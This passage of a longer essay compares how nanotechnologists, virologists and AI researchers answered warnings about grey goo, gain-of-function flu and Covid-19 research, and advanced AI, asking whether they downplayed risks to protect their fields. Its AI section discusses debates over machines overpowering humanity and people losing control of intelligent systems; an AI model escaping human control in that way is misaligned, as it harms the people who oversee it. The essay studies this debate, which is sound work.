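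Few Americans worried about self-replicating machines either. In a 2007 survey, only about one in ten considered them a risk, the lowest figure for any of the seven risks covered, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). The 30 student essays Smalley read had given a very different impression, but they came from one school district and were the best of several hundred.

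The surveys can't show that nanotechnologists were wrong to worry in 2000 or 2003. People may have been calm in 2007 partly because scientists had spent years telling them the machines were impossible. Opinions about an unfamiliar subject can also change quickly.

A field can also suffer without most of the public turning against it. Physics World recalled that a research reactor at Brookhaven in New York State closed after a radioactive leak that posed no health risk but frightened some prominent neighbours. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organization that wanted to suspend nanotechnology research, had earlier stirred up enough protest to make Monsanto abandon a technique for making seeds sterile. Nanotechnologists had good reason to worry about organized opponents, but these cases were poor evidence that ordinary people were panicking about grey goo.

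### From grey goo to nanoparticles

The ETC Group cited possible toxic effects of nanomaterials, which companies were already making, so its case for suspending research did not depend on grey goo. Scientists disagreed about how seriously to take the risk of toxicity. Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre for nanotechnology and the environment at Smalley's university, dismissed self-replicating machines but told Phillips that about 10 percent of nanotechnology spending should go to toxicology. Smalley saw no need for special vigilance and remarked that "we're not advising that you eat nanotech stuff".

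Around 2005 Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists. None said they were particularly worried about the risks, and some were adamant that public concerns had no scientific merit. Mody notes that only one had read peer-reviewed work on the toxicity of nanomaterials. Nearly all the others considered the public irrational but relied on the mass media, as the public did.

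Two years later, a larger survey had different results. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 American adults and 363 highly cited American nanoscientists identically worded questions. The scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits and less worried about most of the risks, but more worried about health and pollution. The percentages below come from Mody, the National Nanotechnology Initiative and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*.

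| Possible risk | Nanoscientists concerned | Public concerned |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | just over 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
| An arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of US jobs | 6% | 38% |
| Self-replicating robots | about 5% | about 10% |

This finding fits poorly with the idea that researchers play down core risks. Many nanoscientists worked with nanomaterials, so strict rules on toxicity would have restricted their own research, whereas a ban on self-replicating machines would not have affected most of them. Yet they were more worried about toxicity. However, what scientists said in the survey may differ from what they would tell a legislator.

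Mody suggests that natural scientists concentrate on risks they can investigate in a laboratory. The biologists at Asilomar had made a similar choice. Toxicologists can test a nanoparticle on cells or animals, but nobody can measure in a laboratory how many jobs the technology will eliminate. Toxicity research also brings scientists grants. The national programme planned to spend $76.4 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2009, and $40.7 million on education, outreach and research into social effects combined.

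The government programme had earlier claimed $68 million of health and safety research for 2006, but the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that this was $55 million too high. It also found $8 million of safety research that the programme had failed to report, which brings the total to about $21 million. Poor record-keeping probably explains part of the error, since a programme that was only trying to look responsible would be unlikely to leave out real safety research.

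Scientists' beliefs about toxicity were also related to how carefully they worked. In a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers that made nanomaterials, 43 percent said their materials posed no special risks. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace and to handle nanomaterial waste separately. If reassurances about toxicity were mistaken, the field's own workers were therefore probably the people most at risk.

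### Was the chemistry simply wrong?

Nanotechnologists may instead have rejected Drexler's warning because they thought his machines would not work. There is good evidence for this explanation. Smalley gave detailed reasons, and the National Research Council found that the key ideas lacked experimental support. *Scientific American* was also ridiculing Drexler in 1996, four years before Joy's essay and before the national programme existed, so that ridicule can't have been a response to the later public alarm.

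Jones gave another reason in a comment on The New Atlantis' blog. He estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and said the American quarrel over Drexler did not matter in China, Korea or Japan. If politics had suppressed a promising line of research in America, scientists elsewhere should have been keen to take it up. Jones thought using microscopes to carry out chemical reactions one at a time, the closest thing to Drexler's idea, had turned out to be harder and less useful than people expected. This evidence is only suggestive, since American opinion could have influenced foreign scientists.

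Doubts about the chemistry are a weaker explanation for why some people claimed more than the evidence supported. Nanoscientists could have said that assemblers were unproven and very difficult to build, which was close to what the National Research Council concluded. Smalley instead told the public that "there will be no such monster". He also did not take up Drexler's call for an independent review, although busy scientists often decline to spend time on ideas they consider hopeless.

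Most chemists probably ignored Drexler because they found his chemistry unconvincing. Concern for the field's reputation better explains why a few of them argued with him so publicly, and why they called his machines impossible rather than just unproven. They shared the name "nanotechnology" with him, so his warnings reflected on their work too. Denying the danger protected them better than condemning it, because calling for a ban on self-replicating machines would have implied that the machines were possible. AI researchers didn't have this problem when they condemned autonomous weapons, since everyone already agreed that somebody could build them.

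Comparing how the same nanotechnologists responded to warnings and to equally speculative promises could help separate the two explanations. Someone who cares only about sound chemistry should object to the promises as readily as to the warnings. The evidence is mixed. Official documents promised tiny devices that would hunt down cancer cells, but Phillips reported that Colvin criticized "recklessly inflated" hopes as well as fears. A systematic comparison would be more informative than another argument about Drexler's designs, because even a working assembler would show only that Smalley was mistaken, not whether he was sincere.

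Smalley died in 2005, but his drafts and letters from before the 2001 article might show whether he worked out his objections before reading Joy's essay or looked for them afterwards.

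## How virologists defended gain-of-function research

Richard Smalley responded to warnings about grey goo by telling the public that nobody could build the machines. Virologists could not make a similar argument in 2011, because two of their teams had just made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The virus, H5N1, had killed nearly 60 percent of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams used ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people, to test whether the virus could become able to spread more easily, and found that it could. Supporters of the research said the results would help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses and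 prepare vaccines.

### Fouchier's two descriptions of his virus

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Sandman's *Science versus Spin* (2012), the conference newspaper quoted him as saying the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" and that this was "very bad news, indeed". *New Scientist* reported that the virus had spread to ferrets in separate cages and killed them. In November, Fouchier told *Science* it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His medical centre's website stated that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", which nobody had tested.

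In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove key details from the two papers, in case someone used them to cause harm. At a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, Fouchier gave a much milder description of his virus. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reported him as saying that it did not yet spread like seasonal or pandemic flu, and that ferrets that caught it through the air did not become severely ill. Fouchier also doubted that H5N1 killed 60 percent of the people it infected, since mild cases probably go undetected, though his medical centre had used that figure without that caveat three months earlier.

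New evidence would be a good reason for such a change, as it partly was for Paul Berg in the 1970s. But Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, said the revisions mostly clarified the old data. Fouchier said that the press had misquoted him, and that he had said all along that the ferrets got sick without dying. Nobody recorded the Malta talk, and the original manuscript is not public, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the advisory board who had read the manuscript, said Fouchier's new account was "not what was in the paper". Imperiale became one of the most prominent advocates of gain-of-function research, so he had no obvious reason to embarrass Fouchier.

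Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought Fouchier had first wanted to attract interest and later to calm people who might block publication. He acknowledged he was inferring this. If he was right, personal ambition explains the change better than concern for the field.

The field's reputation may have mattered more to Fouchier's colleagues. Several virologists told Sandman privately that they were outraged, but in public most flu researchers went along with blaming the press. Sandman concluded that the field had united "in defense of the reputation of one of its own". His informants are anonymous, so others can't check how common their view was. Some scientists also had a simpler reason not to criticize Fouchier, which was that they wanted his paper published.

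Sandman found a similar problem on both sides. He considered three unrelated questions: whether ferrets predict how flu spreads in people, how many mild human cases doctors had missed, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had escaped from a lab. An expert's answer to one should be little help in predicting their answers to the others. Yet supporters of publication usually gave the reassuring answer to all three, and opponents the alarming one. The critics' warnings therefore also need to be discounted somewhat.

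### A pause to reassure the public

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that scientists needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research" and that governments needed time to respond. They described concern about an accidental release as a "perceived fear" and assured the public that highly trained staff had done the work in secure facilities.

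The researchers modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. The signatories of the Berg letter had stopped because their experiments might be dangerous, whereas the flu researchers described their experiments as safe and stopped because other people were afraid of them. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried that a government might halt the research. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported Kawaoka's hope that calm discussion would "find ways to enable the research to go forward".

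These statements openly express a wish to protect the research from outside control. But someone who believes an experiment will help prevent a pandemic also has that reason to protect it, so the statements don't show that the signatories put the field before the public. Other virologists thought the fear itself was the problem. In Virology Blog's *H5N1 facts, not fear* (2012), Peter Palese and Taia Wang wanted the fear "put to rest with solid science and not speculation".

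Sandman called the pause a communication strategy and never a significant safety precaution. It did not affect scientists who had neither signed the letter nor sought American public money, and the signatories did not think their precautions needed much improvement. The agenda for a two-day workshop in December 2012 listed 73 speakers, moderators and panellists, which left less than 14 minutes for each. Sandman also believed one aim was to keep the debate among insiders. That claim is harder to accept because the signatories had publicly proposed an international forum, although they meant it for the scientific community.

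In July 2012, Fouchier said that the researchers should lift the moratorium because the papers were out and countries had had time to review their safety rules (KCUR, 2012). Fauci told the researchers that they still needed to engage with the public. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Dutch advisers still considered the existing precautions in Rotterdam appropriate. Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed the highest level of containment. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers declared an end to the 60-day pause a year after announcing it, although they had argued only that "some countries" had met the conditions for resuming.

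### The split of 2014

After the American laboratory accidents of 2014, critics of gain-of-function research formed the Cambridge Working Group. In a statement of 14 July, quoted in ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen*, they warned that accidents with newly created "potential pandemic pathogens" raised "grave new concerns". A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed the same month. Its members considered studies of dangerous pathogens essential and were confident that researchers could do them safely.

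The two groups were partly arguing about different things. The critics objected to creating new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which is a small part of virology, while the defenders defended research on dangerous pathogens in general. A narrow ban would not have affected most virologists' work, so the risk was separable for the field as a whole, even though it was a core risk for Fouchier and Kawaoka. If researchers readily give up separable risks, more virologists should have been willing to drop these experiments.

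Virologists who defended the research may have doubted that a restriction would stay narrow. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that virologists use "gain of function" for a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk. Some also thought the benefits justified the danger. The New Atlantis cites a 2014 paper in which Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Imperiale argued that advances in scientific understanding should count as a benefit, and that the total benefits might be great enough to justify "our risking more than we otherwise might".

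The critics replied that an escaped flu virus could infect anyone, and that the people at risk had not consented to the danger as volunteers in clinical trials do. Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson therefore wanted to apply a rule from research on human subjects, which requires an experiment to promise results "unprocurable by other methods". Whether Fouchier's ferret experiments would meet it depends on how much researchers could learn from weakened viruses or isolated viral parts.

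Simon Wain-Hobson, an emeritus professor at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and a persistent critic, had a less flattering explanation for virologists' behaviour. He wrote in The Microbiologist that very few of them had spoken openly about the experiments and that "omertà was the default response". But their silence is weak evidence of a motive, because virologists who agreed with Fouchier or had no strong opinion would have kept quiet too.

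### Once in 33 billion years

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, called for a halt until there was a "rigorous, objective, and credible" way to assess the risk. They also estimated the risk themselves. American laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, between 2004 and 2010, or about a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start wider transmission, which gives each laboratory roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic in any one year.

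By the lowest estimates in this debate, such a pandemic would infect 24 percent of the world's seven billion people and kill 1 percent of those infected, or about 17 million people. Even a 0.01 percent chance per laboratory of causing one each year would mean an average of 1,700 deaths per laboratory per year.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that his own laboratory would start an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years. He used the same accident reports but reduced the estimated risk in seven steps.

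| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4-fold | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, trained staff | 10-fold | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3-fold | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold | Studies of treated patients |
| Vaccinated, treated staff give off less virus | 100-fold | His assumption, citing earlier studies |
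| Quarantine after any exposure | 100-fold | Number of contacts avoided |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2-fold | Ferret experiments |

Together these steps make the risk per worker about 11 million times smaller than the critics' highest estimate. Fouchier's laboratory had 10 workers, compared with an average of 34 in the accident data, so the risk per laboratory is about 40 million times smaller.

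The two 100-fold reductions affect Fouchier's estimate most. Without them, it would have been about once in 3 million years. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so they would tend to fail together, and multiplying their effects overstates their combined protection. Fouchier thought that alarms and inspections made noticing very likely, but if one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the chance of spread only about ninefold.

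Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to the first step because seeing no infections with viruses does not make the risk zero. If the true rate were about 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years, so the data can't rule out a rate almost as high as the original 0.2 percent. They preferred the records of one American institute's laboratories, which had three known infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work. That is about 1 percent for every 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

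They added that laboratories usually underreport infections. Concern for reputation may affect the infection data themselves. Wain-Hobson wrote that microbiologists see accidents as professional failures and tend to hush them up. The director of an Australian research institute told him that "just one death" from gain-of-function work would end the programme and the director's job. Such a threat encourages researchers to conceal mistakes as well as to be careful.

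Fouchier reasonably objected that the critics assumed the virus would spread between people like pandemic flu, although it had adapted to ferrets. He also recommended restarting the research only in laboratories with precautions comparable to his. But regulators have to consider how laboratories actually behave. Hvistendahl (2022), in *Experimenting With Disaster, Part 3*, reported that a laboratory that had created a risky avian flu virus had "unacceptable" biosafety protocols.

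This kind of argument also can't justify anywhere near the confidence that a figure of 33 billion years implies. If there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's analysis is badly wrong and the critics' lowest estimate is right, the overall risk is about one in a million each year, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

At a 2015 workshop, after Lipsitch presented his calculations, Fouchier told him, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Both sides had something at stake. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded his transmission research, and that he was an inventor on a patent related to influenza genetics. Lipsitch did not depend on these experiments, so he had much less to lose from a moratorium. But he was promoting other research, and Lipsitch and Galvani also disclosed NIH grants in *Ethical Alternatives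 to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Scientists who compete for the same public money could gain if it moved away from ferret experiments.

### Covid-19 in private and in public

Fouchier also took part in early discussions about the origin of Covid-19. On 31 January 2020 the biologist Kristian Andersen emailed Fauci that some features of the new coronavirus "(potentially) look engineered", adding that further analysis could change his mind. Fauci, Andersen, Fouchier and others discussed this by phone the next day. On 2 February Fouchier wrote to the group that an accusation of engineering would need strong evidence. He thought further debate would distract researchers from urgent work and "do unnecessary harm to science in general and science in China in particular".

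That email directly states a concern for the standing of science and gives two other reasons that someone with no stake in virology could share. But Fouchier did not coauthor the paper that followed.

In March, Andersen and four colleagues wrote in "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine*, that they did "not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In early February, Andersen had privately called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely", according to messages that a congressional subcommittee released in 2023. His co-author Andrew Rambaut had written that they could not distinguish an escape from natural evolution, and had suggested ascribing the virus to natural processes because of the "shit show" that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. This is evidence that he feared a diplomatic quarrel, which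 is different from wanting to protect virology.

Andersen and his co-authors say that they changed their minds as evidence came in, which is how science should work, and deny that officials pressed them to. Researchers found that coronaviruses in pangolins shared one of the features that had looked engineered. This is a good reason to doubt that the virus was engineered, but it is weaker evidence about whether a natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it. In April, Andersen still wrote privately that he was not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in culture. His private doubts are compatible with a real change of mind, but fit poorly with the paper's phrase "any type".

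*The Lancet* had already published a letter condemning "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. The letter's 27 signatories said such theories endangered international cooperation against the virus. Peter Daszak, who organized the letter, ran the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He told prospective signatories that nobody would be able to trace the letter to any one organization. The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal did not add a fuller disclosure until 2021. Whatever Daszak's motive for distancing the letter from his organization, readers in 2020 could not take his interest into account when judging it.

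The New Atlantis reported in early 2025 that most scientists still considered a natural origin likely, while several US agencies, including the CIA, favoured a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. That June, advisers to the World Health Organization also thought the available evidence pointed to animals, but could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information they had requested. Private doubts in 2020 don't show which explanation is true.

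Researchers soon had another reason to avoid the subject. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, and 15 percent said they had received death threats. Researchers who kept quiet after that may have been more concerned about their own safety than their field's reputation.

### From review to prohibition

In 2017, the government replaced its 2014 funding pause with a new review system. If an agency expected a project to create or use a pathogen made more transmissible or harmful in people, a committee would review the project before the agency decided whether to fund it. The New Atlantis found no sign that the system led to any outright rejection. The system allowed two paused projects to resume, and the committee approved a third with changes, though that project's funding then went to safer methods.

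The EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus research fell outside both the pause and the new system. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that the experiments did not count as giving the virus a new function because it could already use human receptors. In May 2021 Senator Rand Paul asked Fauci whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci told him he was "entirely and completely incorrect" (Zimmer and Gorman, 2021). An official using a narrow technical definition can give an accurate answer that sounds evasive to listeners who have a broader one in mind.

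Joe Biden's administration published stricter rules in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. Instead, in May 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order that cut off federal money for gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and called for a new policy. In a White House fact sheet, quoted in AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025), his administration complained that researchers "have not acknowledged the legitimate potential for societal harms". The complaint was unfair to the many scientists who had warned about those harms for over a decade, but it shows that the administration used virologists' defensiveness as an argument.

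The administration then missed its own deadlines. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and replaces the 2024 rules.

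Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy treats research as dangerous if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to useful drugs. The policy covers any biological agent or toxin, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list. Researchers and their institutions must attest that a project is not dangerous, and a single independent board will review cases for all agencies. The policy also forbids some foreign collaborations.

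The agencies had until late October 2026 to set up the board and until late November to publish guidance. Projects that the NIH suspended in June 2025 stay suspended until the agencies finish this work. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society represents the researchers who would lose funding, but its warning could still be right, depending on how broadly the board interprets "dangerous".

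### Defensiveness or the pandemic?

M. Anthony Mills, who wrote the New Atlantis history, argued that virologists were themselves to blame for much of this. Before the pandemic, they never made a forceful case to the public for taking these risks with public money. Instead, they argued with their critics over risk calculations, which in his view could not settle how much danger a society should accept. Mills thought an open political debate would have forced virologists to compromise but might have produced a more lasting policy.

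Asilomar complicates this argument, because biologists were at least as insular there and Congress still left them largely in charge. The obvious difference is that no disaster followed. Excluding the public may leave a field with few supporters when something goes wrong, but exclusion alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause a backlash.

Covid-19 made the danger of a pandemic obvious, whatever its origin. In August 2020 even Imperiale and Casadevall conceded that their opponents had been right about how unprepared the world was. Rules on the research would probably have tightened somewhat however virologists had behaved, as happened in 2014 after accidents that involved no altered viruses.

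But neither the pandemic nor virologists' defensiveness explains why stricter oversight turned into a ban after the election, since the Biden administration had lived through the same pandemic, dealt with the same scientists, and chosen oversight. Defensiveness more plausibly affected how much influence virologists had afterwards. By November 2021 one of them had written, in an article reposted in Hot Air's *Is the debate over the origin of COVID still worth having* (2021), that the reputation of the world's virologists had "taken a major hit". If prominent scientists had said in early 2020 that a natural origin was likely but a laboratory accident was possible, they would have had less to retract, and politicians would have found it harder to dismiss them.

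The political threat may now be encouraging the same habit. In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference there. Wain-Hobson described the meeting in *Spineless. Again*, drawing on a report in *Science*. The participants agreed to oppose biological weapons and "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. They reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, which some of their colleagues work on. Paul Friedrichs, who had led the White House pandemic office under Biden, asked them to be careful how they discussed risks while the government was cutting research budgets. He urged anyone drafting a public statement to "highlight the promise of these technologies".

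## Whether AI researchers played down advanced AI to protect the field

AI researchers, like nanotechnologists before them, had to respond to warnings about machines that nobody had built, whereas the virologists of 2012 were defending experiments they had already done. But AI researchers could not disown the machines as easily as nanotechnologists disowned Drexler's, because building a machine that thinks as well as a person had been one of their field's aims since the 1950s. Any danger from such machines would therefore be a core risk.

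For years the field's main scientific society and several of its best-known members told the public that the danger from advanced AI was remote. Some critics think these sceptics were protecting AI research, while the sceptics say they found the warnings unconvincing.

### AI winters

Early AI researchers made ambitious promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the programs of the time did well on small, tidy examples but failed on real problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI had mostly fallen short of its promises, and they cut funding for AI research at most universities. American military funding also shrank. In the 1980s companies invested heavily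 in "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but that boom collapsed too. Researchers call these slumps AI winters.

The winters damaged the field's funding and its reputation among other scientists. According to Conitzer, an AI researcher, many machine learning researchers stopped calling their work AI. Others kept the name but moved to narrower problems, such as scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope's observations. They learned to avoid "at all costs" anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype.

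A warning that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will become extremely powerful, so to researchers who had lived through an AI winter it sounded like the promises made before it. Taking the warning seriously could make them look foolish to other scientists, which gave them a reason to reject it even if the public never became alarmed. Researchers who feared looking foolish would be wary of both the warnings and the promises, whereas those who feared regulation would dismiss the warnings but welcome the promises.

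Conitzer described an example from the field's 2016 conference in Phoenix, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about his book *Superintelligence*. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve, a clear case of boundary work. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had no data, though he quickly acknowledged that the problem made the lack of data unavoidable.

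### The 2009 panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which organized that conference, had commissioned a study of the subject in 2008. AAAI wrote in the study's terms of reference that "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" made it worth thinking about the long term. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because so many people were worried about intelligent machines.

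About two dozen leading researchers took part in a panel on AI's long-term future, and most of them met at Asilomar in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The panellists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and educating them about AI's promise.

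The panel was openly concerned with public perceptions, and its recommendations were somewhat inconsistent. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which the chairs expected would help show how likely one was. Reassuring the public before doing that research meant announcing the answer in advance. But the panellists were sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's utopian predictions as well as the frightening claims. They also called for research on verifying how complex systems behave and on criminal uses of AI, which a group that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to do.

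The chairs' summary gave little idea of how far opinions differed. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that David McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, said computers would definitely out-think humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. Nobody was silencing McAllester, but readers of the report would not have guessed that he held this view.

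In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist to the panel. Within five years, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman also illustrated the distinction between separable and core risks. He thought the field could agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, because self-driving cars need much of the same technology.

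### The 2016 report and Etzioni's poll

The 2009 panel led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University (Horvitz, 2014). The study's first report, in September 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The report also warned that public fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe. This was openly a worry about the field's freedom, though the report argued that the public would lose too. Peter Stone, who chaired the group that wrote the report, and Etzioni, one of its members, had both been on the 2009 panel.

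The same month, Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review that claimed most experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. It rested on an anonymous poll that the AAAI had sent that March to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers with long and significant records. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the only question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent:

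| When the fellows expected superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| Eventually, but more than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Within a decade | 0% |

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted this as a lack of concern because he considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell argued that people could ignore much of climate change by the same reasoning, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

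Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so neither survey is strong evidence of what senior researchers as a group think.

In his response, Etzioni said that scientists should assess the risk using data and that his article had offered some. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The poll was good evidence that few fellows expected superintelligence soon, but it could not support the conclusion Etzioni drew from it. Someone might draw such a conclusion to protect the field, or because they honestly thought distant risks were not worth worrying about.

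### The case that researchers were protecting their field

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes advanced AI can't be fully controlled, made the most direct accusation. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he compared AI researchers with tobacco and oil companies. He argued that people whose careers, reputations and funding depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. They also have reason to fear that admitting any danger will lead to expensive safety requirements, a moratorium or a ban.

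Yampolskiy's best evidence is an incident from his own work. After he co-wrote a paper on how somebody might deliberately design a dangerous AI, some senior researchers got in touch, worried about its possible effect on the future development and funding of AI research. If his account is accurate, these researchers said in private that they wanted to protect the field. But he did not name them or say how many there were, and they may also have worried that the paper would give criminals ideas.

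Russell observed a similar reaction in the audiences he spoke to. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he distinguished people who deny the risks from people who accept that the risks are real but deflect attention from them, some on the grounds that "it's best not to mention them at all". Russell and Dafoe had already answered one common form of deflection, the complaint that people who discuss AI's risks ignore its benefits. They compared it to saying that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns ignore the benefits of cheap electricity.

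Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was more cautious about motives, writing in 2018 that scepticism about superintelligence appeared to be mostly honest debate, though some of it might be political. His main concern was that large companies might later encourage doubt to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had. Baum also suggested that some people might reject the idea of superintelligence, even if it is true, because a machine that outperforms people threatens their self-worth.

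Researchers' interests might bias what they say about AI, but the same is true of almost everyone in the debate. Yampolskiy's field gains attention when people fear AI, and critics have called the warnings self-serving.

### The sceptics' reasons

Sceptics disagreed with the warnings partly because they expected advanced AI to take longer. Many AI researchers thought the field still lacked several basic ideas. They had seen computers beat the world chess champion using methods that were useless for most other problems, so impressive results no longer persuaded them that human-level AI was close. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who sat on the 2009 panel, thought the distant future was too uncertain to plan for. Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for general AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk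 Skepticism*, collected dozens of such arguments and rejected nearly all of them, but wrote that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic had a hidden motive.

Others doubted the threat itself. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald reprinted answers that a website had gathered from ten AI experts. Eight of them thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. Scott Fahlman argued that humans' instincts to survive and dominate came from evolution, which AI systems would not have gone through. Alan Bundy thought the real danger came from machines too stupid for the jobs people gave them. He also said he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest one to produce general intelligence.

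Fahlman also openly wanted to protect the field from outside control. He wrote that "the last thing the field needs" was for people who knew nothing about AI to decide that it needed regulation. His argument about instincts is separate, and its merit doesn't depend on whether he ever received a grant. In the same answer, he warned that AI would eliminate many jobs, perhaps leaving a few billionaires as the only winners. That risk comes from the field's main purpose, automating human work, so he was willing to discuss at least one core risk.

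### What researchers said anonymously

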